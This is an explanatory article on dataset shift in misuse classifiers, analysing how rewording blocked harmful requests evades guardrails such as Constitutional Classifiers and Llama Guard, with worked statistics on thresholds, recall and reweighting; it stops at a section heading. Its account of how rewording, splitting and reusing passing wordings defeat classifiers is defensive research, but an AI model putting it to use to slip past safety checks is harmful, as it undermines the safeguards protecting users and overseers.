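# Dataset Shift in Misuse Classifiers When Harmful Requests Are Reworded

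## Misuse classifiers and the three kinds of dataset shift

A misuse classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that labels a request to an AI system, or a request together with the system's answer, as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside the main language model and withhold help when the label is "harmful." People whose requests the classifier blocks often reword them and try again. This adversarial rewording keeps the aim of a harmful request but changes its form so that the classifier no longer blocks it. The classifier then receives text unlike its training data, a mismatch that statisticians call dataset shift. They distinguish several kinds, and a remedy that works for one can fail for another.

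### How a score becomes a block

A classifier can check the request before the main model answers, or check the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that uses an input classifier for the request and an output classifier for the answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Once the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

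Some answers look harmless until one reads the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This took about 50% more compute, so they put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small one screens all traffic and passes on about a tenth of it. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage, because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger classifier.

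Many guardrails are language models with extra training for this one task. The templates in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) show a common design. The guardrail receives a list of unsafe content categories and a conversation, then replies "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories. *TWGuard* (2026) explains how to get a numerical score from Llama Guard, a family of guardrails from Meta. If the model gave its first word probability $p$, the score is $p$ when that word is "unsafe" and $1-p$ when it is "safe".

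A misuse classifier gives each text $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the system blocks $x$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Lowering $\tau$ blocks more requests, both harmful and harmless. The Bangla-language guardrail in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses requests with an unsafe score of 0.43 or above and sends requests to review when the model's confidence in its label is too low. It also has a setting with a threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harmful requests.

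Developers choose the threshold using a sample of data. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This controls how often the system refuses ordinary users, but not how many harmful requests get through, least of all those phrased in ways the developers had no examples of.

### Counting the errors

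Suppose that 100,000 requests reach a system and that 100 of them are harmful. A classifier blocks 90 of the harmful ones and also 1% of the harmless ones. (The numbers are invented, but harmful requests really are rare in ordinary traffic.)

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 (false positives, FP) | 98,901 (true negatives, TN) | 99,900 |
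| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

"Positive" here means harmful, the usual convention, which *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) also follows. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, $TP/(TP+FN)$, here 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, $FP/(FP+TN)$, here 1%.
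- Precision is the share of blocked requests that really are harmful, $TP/(TP+FP)$, here about 8%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, $2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}/(\text{precision}+\text{recall})$, here 0.15.
- Accuracy is the share of all requests that get the right label, $(TP+TN)$ over the total, here 98.99%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A program that blocks nothing gets 99,900 of the 100,000 requests right, so its accuracy of 99.9% is higher than that of the classifier that catches nine harmful requests in ten.

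A less obvious weakness of F1 is that it depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same classifier's precision rises to 98.9% and its F1 to 0.94, though its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. Benchmarks often contain a far larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does, so an F1 from a benchmark does not carry over to deployment. Recall and the false-positive rate do carry over, provided that the harmful and harmless requests themselves look the same in both places.

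González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, write down the identity behind this. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, then

$$\text{share blocked} = \text{recall} \cdot \pi + \text{false-positive rate} \cdot (1-\pi).$$

In the example, the flagged share is $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999$, or 1.089%, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, the false positives. The share of real traffic that a system blocks is therefore a rough estimate of its false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues brought the flagged share down to 0.05%, but neither figure measures recall.

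The measures have to be read in pairs, because a guardrail can do well on one and poorly on another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guardrails on medical questions and found that Google's ShieldGemma and a version of Llama Guard both blocked over 98% of the harmful ones. But Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Conversely, *TRACE* (2026) warns that a guardrail can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

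AUC, another common measure, is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold or the share of harmful requests, which makes it convenient for comparing models but can hide a failure. If the scores of all harmful requests fall from 0.9 to 0.3 while harmless requests stay at 0.1, AUC remains 1, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 100% to zero.

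Attack success rate is the share of attempts to get harmful help that succeed. For a classifier alone, it is one minus recall, measured on the attacks. For a whole system, it also depends on the main model, which may refuse on its own. Sharma and colleagues report that their guarded system refused over 95% of attack attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without classifiers. If every attempt that escapes refusal counts as a success, the rate fell from 86% to under 5%. In their tests with human attackers, they counted successes more strictly, accepting an answer only if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Attack success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only when both count successes in the same way.

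### Where the labels come from

All of these counts depend on someone having decided which requests are harmful. Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a document that lists permitted and restricted categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each category, and each example takes its label from its category. Sharma and colleagues see an advantage in being able to revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain. But revising the rules can also change the correct label of a sentence whose wording stays the same.

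People who apply the same policy can also disagree. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of slurs that members of a minority have reclaimed, which are abusive from one speaker and friendly from another. Even human annotators find it hard to say whether a sentence is toxic without knowing the speaker. So it makes sense to treat the label as uncertain even when the text is known. The probability that a labeller applying the policy calls a request harmful is close to 0 or 1 for most requests and somewhere in between for disputed ones.

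### Two distributions, each written two ways

Let $x$ be the text that the classifier receives (for an exchange classifier, the request plus the answer) and let $y$ be its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The source distribution $P$ is the distribution of the pairs $(x,y)$ on which the developers trained the classifier. The target distribution $Q$ is the distribution of the pairs that now occur, including those with reworded requests. Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, describe the typical situation, in which there is a large labelled sample from $P$ and a smaller sample from $Q$ that may or may not have labels.

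One can factor any distribution over such pairs in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The first form combines how common a text is with how likely that text is to be harmful. The second combines the share of requests that are harmful with what harmful and harmless requests look like. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but they differ in which factor we can plausibly assume stays fixed when conditions change.

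Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, argue that the natural way to factor the joint distribution depends on the direction of causation. In credit card fraud, the user's behaviour determines the label, so P(y|x)P(x) is natural. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so P(x|y)P(y) is natural. Misuse requests fit both cases to some extent, because labellers derive the label from the text, but the writer's purpose came before the text.

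### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs (covariates) changes but the probability that any given input is harmful stays the same, so $Q(x) \ne P(x)$ and $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter raising its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A classifier that labels tweets about a politician as positive or negative then received longer tweets, but a tweet's length does not make it more or less likely to be positive.

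A change in the mix of inputs can raise a classifier's error even when every old label is still correct. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of short texts and 40% of long ones because it had few long ones to train on. Its overall error is 2.4% when 1% of the texts are long, and 21% when half are.

Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), argues that covariate shift by itself should not matter. For example, a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk of lung cancer for someone with given smoking habits. A model that has the risk right for every kind of person needs no correction. But if the model is wrong somewhere, like a straight line fitted to curved data, the shift can move more of the inputs to where the fit is bad. This caveat matters more than the general rule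 for text classifiers, because no training set covers every way of phrasing a request.

Label shift means that the share of harmful requests changes, $Q(y) \ne P(y)$, while the distribution of requests within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same, $Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$. Maity and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, in which more people are ill than usual but the illness produces the same symptoms.

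Label shift alters the probability that a given input is harmful, and Bayes' rule says by how much. With $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ for the harmful shares under $P$ and $Q$,

$$\frac{Q(y=1 \mid x)}{Q(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_Q/(1-\pi_Q)}{\pi_P/(1-\pi_P)}.$$

If a classifier is trained on data that is half harmful and then used on traffic in which one request in a thousand is harmful, a text that had a 99% probability of being harmful in training now has odds of $99 \times 1/999$, or a probability of about 9%. The correction multiplies the odds of every text by the same factor, so the order of the scores stays the same and moving the threshold is enough.

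Developers often create this shift on purpose. Storkey describes how people who study rare events discard common cases to balance the training set, then have to correct the model's outputs for the known bias. Some skip the correction and prefer the results. He reads this as an unstated judgement that missing a rare case is worse than raising a false alarm. Developers of misuse classifiers may well agree.

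Concept shift, which some statisticians call posterior drift, is a change in the probability that a given input is harmful: $Q(y \mid x) \ne P(y \mid x)$. Maity and colleagues give the example of a disease that becomes less common in some group because doctors have found a treatment, so the same patient record now goes with a lower risk. For a misuse classifier, the plainest case is a new policy. If the policy's owner restricts a topic that was previously allowed, the old examples on that topic have the wrong label, and training on more of them makes the classifier worse. Michel points to the extreme case, in which the target reverses every label, so a classifier that is right on one task is wrong on the other.

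These definitions overlap. Label shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, as the formula above shows, so it meets the bare condition for concept shift. In practice, the two differ because the effect of label shift on every text follows from a single number, the new share of harmful requests, while a policy change can alter $P(y \mid x)$ for some texts and not others. González and colleagues also point out that if no text could be both harmful and harmless, a change in the share of harmful requests would leave $P(y \mid x)$ intact and count as both label shift and covariate shift.

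### A vocabulary that authors use differently

The term covariate shift comes from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira was concerned with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions sampled differ from the whole population, and proposed weighting each observation to correct for the difference. The term dataset shift, meaning any difference between training and later data, comes from the 2009 volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, which grew out of a 2006 workshop. Its preface gives the example of a spam filter that took years to develop, during which the spam changed.

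By 2012, researchers were using the terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions from the literature and found that some authors used "covariate shift" for a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which others required to stay fixed. Their own paper is inconsistent about label shift, which they call prior probability shift. Its formal definition holds $P(x \mid y)$ fixed, but its concluding summary holds $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. González and colleagues list half a dozen further names for label shift, including "target shift" and "class-prior change". Michel cites the 2009 volume for concept shift, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that the volume does not mention it.

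Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "concept shift" only when the mix of inputs, $P(x)$, stays the same, whereas González and colleagues use it whether or not $P(x)$ changes. The looser definition is more useful for misuse classifiers, since users can change their wording in the same month that a company changes its policy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify cases where $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ both change as "other types" of shift, which they thought were rare and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve.

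Yet the same paper lists adversarial classification, such as spam filtering and network intrusion detection, among the main causes of dataset shift. It says that an adversary who works around a classifier can introduce "any possible kind of dataset shift", including the kind the paper had set aside.

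## How rewording changes the inputs, the labels or both

Whether rewording produces covariate shift or concept shift depends on whether the label describes the text or the sender's purpose, and on how much of the text the classifier uses. The distinction matters for retraining because every old labelled example is still correct under covariate shift, but some are no longer correct under concept shift.

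### Aim, form and text

A request has an aim (what the sender wants) and a form (its language, register, length and framing). Its text is $x = g(a, f)$, where $a$ is the aim and $f$ is the form. Adversarial rewording changes $f$ to $f'$ and keeps $a$ the same. Michel calls a shift "local" when, as here, transforming individual data points yields the new distribution. He also points out that there is no straightforward way to measure how close two sentences are in meaning. Whether a rewording has kept the aim is therefore a judgement that people can get wrong.

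The classifier receives only $x$. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) offers a model of data under attack that fits this situation. Each item has a class $Y$, legitimate or malicious, and a marker $A$ for whether the adversary has altered it, so that

$$p(X, Y, A) = p(Y)\,p(A \mid Y)\,p(X \mid Y, A).$$

In the paper's spam example, the adversary alters every spam email and no legitimate one, and the share of spam stays the same as in the training data. For a misuse classifier, this means that $Q(x \mid y=1)$ differs from $P(x \mid y=1)$, while harmless requests look as they did before and the harmful share has not moved. Writing Bayes' rule for $Q$ and for $P$ and dividing one by the other gives

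$$\frac{Q(y=1 \mid x)}{Q(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{Q(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=1)}.$$

The last factor is how many times more common the text has become among harmful requests. Suppose 2% of the people who send a certain text mean harm, and harmful senders start to use that text ten times as often. The odds of harm go from 2/98 to 20/98, so the probability of harm rises from 2% to about 17%.

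The factor varies from text to text, which it does not do under label shift, so the correct ranking of the texts can change. Moving the threshold cannot fix a changed ranking.

### When the text alone fixes the label

Some rules can be applied from the text alone. A request for help with acquiring a restricted chemical breaks the policy in plain English, legal prose or Portuguese, whoever sends it. If every rule is like this, $P(y=1 \mid x)$ is 0 or 1 for each text. The odds are then zero or infinite, so multiplying them by a positive finite factor doesn't change them, and rewording causes only covariate shift.

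Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows more generally that if the inputs determine the class, any two distributions are related by covariate shift, however different they are. So calling a change covariate shift implies nothing about a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. Tasche also notes that covariate shift can hold formally when the new inputs have probability zero under $P$, but then their correct labels cannot be learned from the source data. This happens when a classifier trained only on English requests receives its first Portuguese ones. They have the same labels under the policy as they would in English, but whether the classifier assigns those labels depends on what its underlying language model has already learned about Portuguese.

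### When harmful and harmless senders write the same text

A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may come from a nurse or from someone planning a poisoning. If the label represents the sender's purpose, the probability of harm for this question is strictly between 0 and 1, and the formula above applies in full. When harmful senders switch to this wording, that probability rises, which is concept shift.

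Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, study the same question for people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants. They separate features that cause the true outcome from features that only correlate with it. Paying off a debt may make an applicant more likely to repay the next loan, but describing the same job more impressively leaves the chance of default unchanged.

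Suppose that people can change only the correlated features. If $\Delta$ is the rule by which they turn an original input $x$ into a new one $x'$, then for inputs that one can count,

$$Q(y=1 \mid x') = \sum_{x:\,\Delta(x)=x'} \frac{P(x)}{Q(x')}\,P(y=1 \mid x).$$

The new probability of harm at $x'$ is a weighted average over all the requests that end up there. If 70 requests with a 10% probability of harm already had a certain wording and 30 requests with a 90% probability are reworded to match it, the probability for that wording becomes $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9$, or 34%. Both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld write that the new conditional probability has to "remember" the original label.

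Rewording changes only $P(x)$ when the features cause the outcome and the unobserved causes are independent of the features. This is the case when a labeller reads a request and applies a written policy, because the label follows from the text. The constitution that Anthropic uses, for example, describes categories of content, so its labels apply to texts more than to people. A label for the sender's purpose is different, because the purpose causes the text and does not change when the request is reworded.

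When the text is a symptom, more labelled examples of the same wording will not separate the nurse from the poisoner, since Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that this uncertainty comes from missing information and not from a small sample. An operator would need something outside the text, such as the rest of the conversation. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also show that, in this case, the old distribution is enough to construct the best possible classifier if one knows exactly how people respond. One does know in their model, because everyone weighs the same benefit against a known cost, but nobody has such a formula for people who reword requests to a chatbot.

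In their model, unlike in the spam example, everyone who gains from a better decision changes their features, including people whom the classifier misjudged. This is probably more realistic for chatbots. In the invented example of 100,000 requests in the previous section, 999 of the 1,089 blocked requests were harmless, and some of those senders will rephrase and try again. If the new wording becomes more common among harmless requests too, the odds that a request with that wording is harmful rise less, and can even fall, because they are multiplied by the factor of increase among harmful requests divided by the factor among harmless ones.

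### When the rewording changes the correct label

Suppose someone's request about acquiring a restricted chemical is blocked, and they ask instead how chemical bonds form. Their purpose may be the same, but the new question is school chemistry, which the policy permits. The rewording has removed so much of the original request that the correct label is now "harmless."

The rule that connects texts to labels has not changed here. This person's request has a different label because its text is different. If developers take a blocked request, produce variants of it and copy the old label onto each one, some variants will have the wrong label under the policy. Training on them teaches the classifier to block school chemistry. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's model, one has to work out the true outcome again from the changed features, and a reworded request likewise has to be labeled again from its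 new text.

Splitting a harmful request across several messages causes a related problem when the policy applies to the whole conversation but the classifier scores one message at a time. Each message can be harmless when read alone, even though the conversation breaks the policy. Splitting doesn't change the conversation's label, but no single message contains enough information to determine it. The same message also appears in harmless conversations, and the probability that it belongs to a harmful one rises as more people split their requests, which is concept shift at the message level.

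### When the policy changes and the wording does not

A policy revision changes $P(y \mid x)$ on the day it takes effect, even if nobody has reworded a request. González and colleagues describe the simplest form, in which the label depends on a continuous quantity and someone moves the cut-off. The mix of inputs stays the same, but the share of positives and the probability of a positive label for a given input both change.

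They label Amazon reviews positive or negative by choosing a cut point in the star ratings. Of their 7.8 million book reviews, 83.6% are positive if the cut lies between two and three stars, and 58.2% if it lies between four and five. Moving the cut from the lower point to the higher one therefore reverses the labels of about a quarter of the reviews, although their text stays the same. Similarly, if a misuse policy rates requests by severity and blocks everything above a certain level, moving that level can change a request's label without any change in its wording.

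González and colleagues conclude that no model can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind, and that adapting requires new labelled examples. This is manageable after a policy revision, because the policy's owner knows when it happened and which rule changed, and labellers can review the old texts. But when harmful senders adopt a wording that harmless people also use, nobody announces the change.

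### How the representation decides the kind of shift

A classifier turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and bases its decision on those numbers. Two texts with the same representation get the same score, even if their labels differ. As a result, covariate shift over texts can become concept shift over representations.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 900 are in plain wording and 100 are in a formal register. Ninety of the plain requests and one of the formal ones are harmful. The senders of 60 harmful plain requests then reword them in the formal register.

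| | Plain wording | Formal register | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before the switch | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 91 of 1,000 |
| Harmful after the switch | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 61 of 160 (38%) | 91 of 1,000 |

Each text has the same label as before. The 60 requests are harmful in both plain and formal wording, and the harmless formal requests are still harmless. This is covariate shift for a classifier that uses the full text. For a classifier whose representation records only the register, it is concept shift, because the probability of harm in the formal register has risen from 1% to 38%. The odds formula gives the same result, since formal wording has become 61 times as common among harmful requests and the odds of harm in that register have therefore risen from 1/99 to 61/99.

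The best decision can change with it. If such a classifier blocks whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%, it should block plain requests and allow formal ones before the switch, and do the reverse afterwards. Plentiful old data make this harder to learn. If the developers pool the 160 current formal requests, 61 of them harmful, with 10,000 old ones, of which 1% were harmful, the pooled rate is 161 of 10,160, or 1.6%, and the classifier keeps allowing formal requests. If 60 wrongly blocked harmless senders had also switched to the formal register, the true rate of harm among current formal requests would be 61 of 220, about 28%.

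This example closely resembles what González and colleagues call "local covariate shift", in which one hidden subgroup of the positive class grows while the negative class looks the same. For instance, ecologists count plankton in broad groups of species, and a group often grows because a single species in it has multiplied. González and colleagues assume that $P(y \mid x)$ hardly changes under mild conditions, but warn that an abrupt change can break this assumption. The jump from 1% to 38% in this example is abrupt enough to break it.

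Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general formula. If $\phi$ turns a text into its representation $z$, then

$$Q(y=1 \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} P(y=1 \mid x)\,Q(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} Q(x)}.$$

When a representation $\phi$ maps several texts to the same value $z$, $P(y=1 \mid z)$ is the average of their probabilities of harm, weighted by how common each text is. Under covariate shift, each text keeps its own probability of harm, but the weights come from the target distribution, so the average can change. Earlier researchers concluded that covariate shift carries over to the representation in general only if $\phi$ is invertible, meaning that the text can be recovered from $z$. Tasche proves that a weaker condition is enough. The representation has to be *sufficient*, meaning that $P(y=1 \mid z)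 = P(y=1 \mid x)$, so the rest of the text adds nothing about the label once $z$ is known. A sufficient representation preserves covariate shift for every target distribution that overlaps with the source, and an insufficient one fails to do so for at least some of them.

The smallest representation is the classifier's verdict, "block" or "allow," and it is almost never sufficient. Tasche shows this with a one-dimensional example in which 30% of the source items are positive, with negative items centred on 0 and positive items on 1.5. The target items centre on 2.5, and each value keeps its probability of being positive, so about 76% of the target items are positive. An estimate based only on the verdicts of a classifier that cuts at even odds, assuming each verdict is as reliable as it was on the source, gives about 63%. Tasche finds that the estimate is wrong at other thresholds too. Label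 shift, by contrast, survives any loss of information in the representation.

A representation can allow perfect classification on the source data and still fail on the target data. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, each input has two coordinates, and only the second determines the label. On the source data the two always have opposite signs, so a rule that uses either one makes no errors. On the target data they always have the same sign, so the rule based on the second coordinate still makes no errors, but the rule based on the first is always wrong. Suppose the first coordinate represents a polite tone and the second represents harmful content. If every harmful request in training was rude and every harmless one polite, a developer cannot tell from the training data which of the two the classifier has learned. Tone alone is a sufficient representation on the source data, but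 Tasche's theorem does not help, because polite harmful requests never occurred there.

Overlap between source and target inputs does not solve the problem on its own either. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) constructs a case in which every target input also occurs in the source and each input keeps its label probability. The label depends on one coordinate, and the target has more inputs where that coordinate is high, but the representation keeps only a different coordinate, whose distribution is the same in the source and the target. A developer who compares representations before and after the change would find no shift, yet the error persists however much data there is. If the label flips sharply halfway along the relevant coordinate, the share of positives can rise from 50% to 70% without changing the distribution of representations.

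Covariate shift is easy to defend over full texts, but the old data contain hardly any of the new texts because full texts almost never repeat. Johansson and colleagues note that overlap becomes less likely as the inputs gain dimensions. A developer who uses a coarser representation $z$ gets plenty of overlap but risks $P(y \mid z)$ changing between the old and new data.

The size of the shift also depends on what the classifier reads. Rewording a request changes everything an input classifier reads. The answer should change less, because a useful answer has to serve the same aim. A classifier that also reads the answer may therefore face a smaller shift, unless the main model copies the request's new form in its reply.

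### Why successful rewordings are not a random sample

A developer might estimate recall on reworded requests by generating many rewordings and measuring the share the classifier catches. In deployment, people who are blocked try again and keep the rewordings that get through. Those rewordings are selected for evading the classifier, so its recall on them is zero by definition.

If the classifier misses 1% of rewordings and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries gets through is $1 - 0.99^n$, or about 10% for 10 tries and 63% for 100. Real tries are not independent. If all of someone's rewordings share a feature that the classifier recognises, a hundred tries may be no more likely to succeed than a few independent ones, but if the person learns from each refusal, they succeed sooner.

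The effect is larger when senders reuse a wording that works. Suppose that a classifier catches 99% of fresh rewordings, and that 100 harmful senders each try up to 100 rewordings, stopping at the first one that works. They make about 63 tries each on average, or 6,340 in total, of which about 63 get through. Each successful sender then sends 50 more requests in the same wording, all of which pass, adding about 3,170 requests. The classifier blocks about 6,280 of the 9,510 harmful requests, so its overall recall is 66%, although its recall on fresh rewordings is still 99%.

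Selection by the classifier alone produces covariate shift. Whether a text passes depends only on the text, so each text that passes keeps its probability of harm. Tasche uses this kind of selection to prove his theorem. But how often someone tries depends on the sender. If people with harmful aims try more often than people with harmless ones, harmful requests accumulate in the wordings that pass, and the probability of harm rises for any wording that both groups use.

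Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a similar problem in credit scoring, called "reject inference", where the next model can't be trained on applicants the previous one rejected. An operator who reviews only blocked requests has the opposite gap, with labels for the rewordings that were blocked but not for those that got through.

### Arguments for covariate shift and for concept shift

The argument for treating rewording as covariate shift is that labellers read a text and apply a policy, so a reworded text with the same aim gets the same label. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) builds a theory on the assumption that the true relation between inputs and labels stays fixed while an adversary moves the inputs to where the current model does worst, possibly outside the range of the training data. The best possible model is then the same before and after the move. On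 this view, rewording reveals inputs that the classifier would already have got wrong, so developers need more examples of such inputs and have no reason to discard old ones.

The case for concept shift starts from the fact that a classifier acts on a representation of the text. Under Tasche's theorem, an insufficient representation may still survive some particular shifts, and an ordinary change, such as an influx of new users, might be one of them. Rewording is much less likely to be, because blocked people keep changing their wording until the classifier confuses harmful with harmless requests, which is the kind of shift an insufficient representation does not survive. Many texts also have both harmful and harmless uses, so their label depends on the sender even given the full text. Liang concedes part of this argument, that in models that describe the inputs given the label, changing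 the inputs could also shift the concept.

Both arguments are sound, but the first is about full texts with labels that describe the text, and the second is about representations or about labels that describe the sender. Which one applies to retraining depends on which part of the classifier the developers update. If they keep the representation and refit only the last step, the jump from 1% to 38% is real concept shift, and training on the old formal requests moves the classifier in the wrong direction. If they retrain the whole model, it may learn to tell the 60 new requests from the 99 harmless ones, except where the texts are identical, and the old examples are then useful again.

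### A test to tell the cases apart

A practitioner can find out which case applies with a few hundred labels and three checks.

1. **Relabel blind.** Mix reworded requests with old training examples, remove the dates and the classifier's scores, and ask labellers to apply the current policy. If their labels for the old texts differ from the stored ones, either the policy or people's reading of it has changed. Some disagreement is normal, so a second group should label the same texts to show how much. Michel treats a mismatch between annotators as a form of concept shift in its own right.
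2. **Compare labels on matched pairs.** Pair each reworded request with its original, and have different people label the two halves. If the original is harmful and the rewording is not, the rewording has changed the correct label, and developers must not copy the old one.
3. **Check benign use of the same form.** Draw a random sample of all requests in the new form, including those that the classifier allowed, and count the harmful ones. In the worked example, 50 formal requests would contain on average half a harmful request before the switch and 19 after it. Then ask whether labellers can separate harmful from harmless using only the text.

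| Result | What has changed | Value of the old labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels agree, and the form has almost no benign use | The inputs | Correct, but few resemble the new requests |
| Labels agree, the form has benign use, and labellers can separate the two by reading | The inputs, and also the probability of harm given a coarse representation | Correct, but misleading if the representation stays fixed |
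| Labellers cannot separate harmful from harmless by reading | The probability of harm given the text | They understate the risk of this wording |
| Original and rewording get different labels | The correct label of the request | Correct for the originals, wrong if copied to the rewordings |
| Old texts get new labels | The policy, or how people read it | Wrong under the changed rules until someone relabels them |

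More than one row can apply at once, so the blind relabelling should come first. Until the old texts have labels under the current policy, a disagreement in the other two checks could come from a change in policy or from the rewording.

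## What can be proved and done without labels for the reworded requests

The three checks above need people to label new requests. Until then, a developer has only the old labelled requests from $P$ and a log of new, unlabelled requests from $Q$. Adapting a classifier using only these data is called unsupervised domain adaptation. Under covariate shift the old labels are still correct, so the developer can reweight the old examples to match the new proportions, provided the old data contain enough requests in the new wording. If they don't, no method can guarantee a good classifier without either new labels or an assumption about how the new wording relates to the old one.

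### Reweighting the old examples

Let $\ell(h(x),y)$ be 1 if classifier $h$ gets the label of $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The error on $Q$ is the average of $\ell$ over the new requests:

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) = \sum_{x,y} Q(x)\,Q(y \mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

The second step uses covariate shift to replace $Q(y \mid x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$, then multiplies and divides by $P(x)$. Dividing by $P(x)$ requires overlap, meaning that $P(x)$ is positive wherever $Q(x)$ is. The right-hand side is an average over old requests in which each mistake counts $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ times. This density ratio is how many times more common an input is under $Q$ than under $P$. Shimodaira proposed this weighting, now called importance weighting, in 2000.

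A developer can use the weights to estimate an existing classifier's error on the new traffic, or to train a new classifier that minimises the weighted error. As Storkey's smoking example implies, weighted training helps only if the classifier can't fit every kind of input well at the same time.

Nobody knows $P(x)$ or $Q(x)$ for text, so the developer has to estimate the ratio. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a university course, lists seven ways to do this, from histograms to "discriminative learning", which trains a second model to tell old requests from new ones. If that model gives a request the probability $c(x)$ of being new, then

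$$w(x) = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} \cdot \frac{n_P}{n_Q},$$

where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of old and new requests it was trained on. With equal numbers, a request that the model considers 80% likely to be new is four times as common under $Q$ as under $P$. None of this requires knowing which requests are harmful.

### What the weights cost

Suppose that a developer has 200,000 labelled old requests, of which 200 (0.1%) are in legal prose, and that legal prose makes up half of the new traffic. Each old request in legal prose gets a weight of $0.5/0.001 = 500$, and every other request gets $0.5/0.999$, or about 0.5. The usual measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size:

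$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{(200 \cdot 500 + 199{,}800 \cdot 0.5)^2}{200 \cdot 500^2 + 199{,}800 \cdot 0.5^2} \approx 800.$$

The weighted estimate is therefore about as noisy as one from 800 labelled requests drawn from the new traffic, so weighting reduces the effective size of the old sample by 99.6%. Nearly all of the noise comes from the 200 requests in legal prose, which carry half of the total weight.

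The figure of 800 makes the problem look smaller than it is for a misuse classifier, because few of those 200 requests are likely to be harmful. If 1% are, two requests have to represent every harmful request in legal prose, and recall estimated from them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The sample quickly becomes too small as the wording gets rarer. If legal prose made up one in a million old requests, overlap would still hold mathematically, but a sample of 200,000 would have an 82% chance of containing no legal prose. Each legal-prose request would have a weight of 500,000, and the formula gives an expected effective sample size of 0.8.

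If $P$ contains no legal prose, the weight for legal prose is $0.5/0$, which is undefined. The calculation can still return an error estimate, but it may be far too low. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of ordinary requests and 60% of those in legal prose, so its true error on the new traffic, half of which is legal prose, is 31%. The old sample has only ordinary requests, each with a weight of 0.5, so the weighted error is 1%. If the developer rescales the weights to average 1, as many do, it is 2%.

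### A bound on the error after the shift

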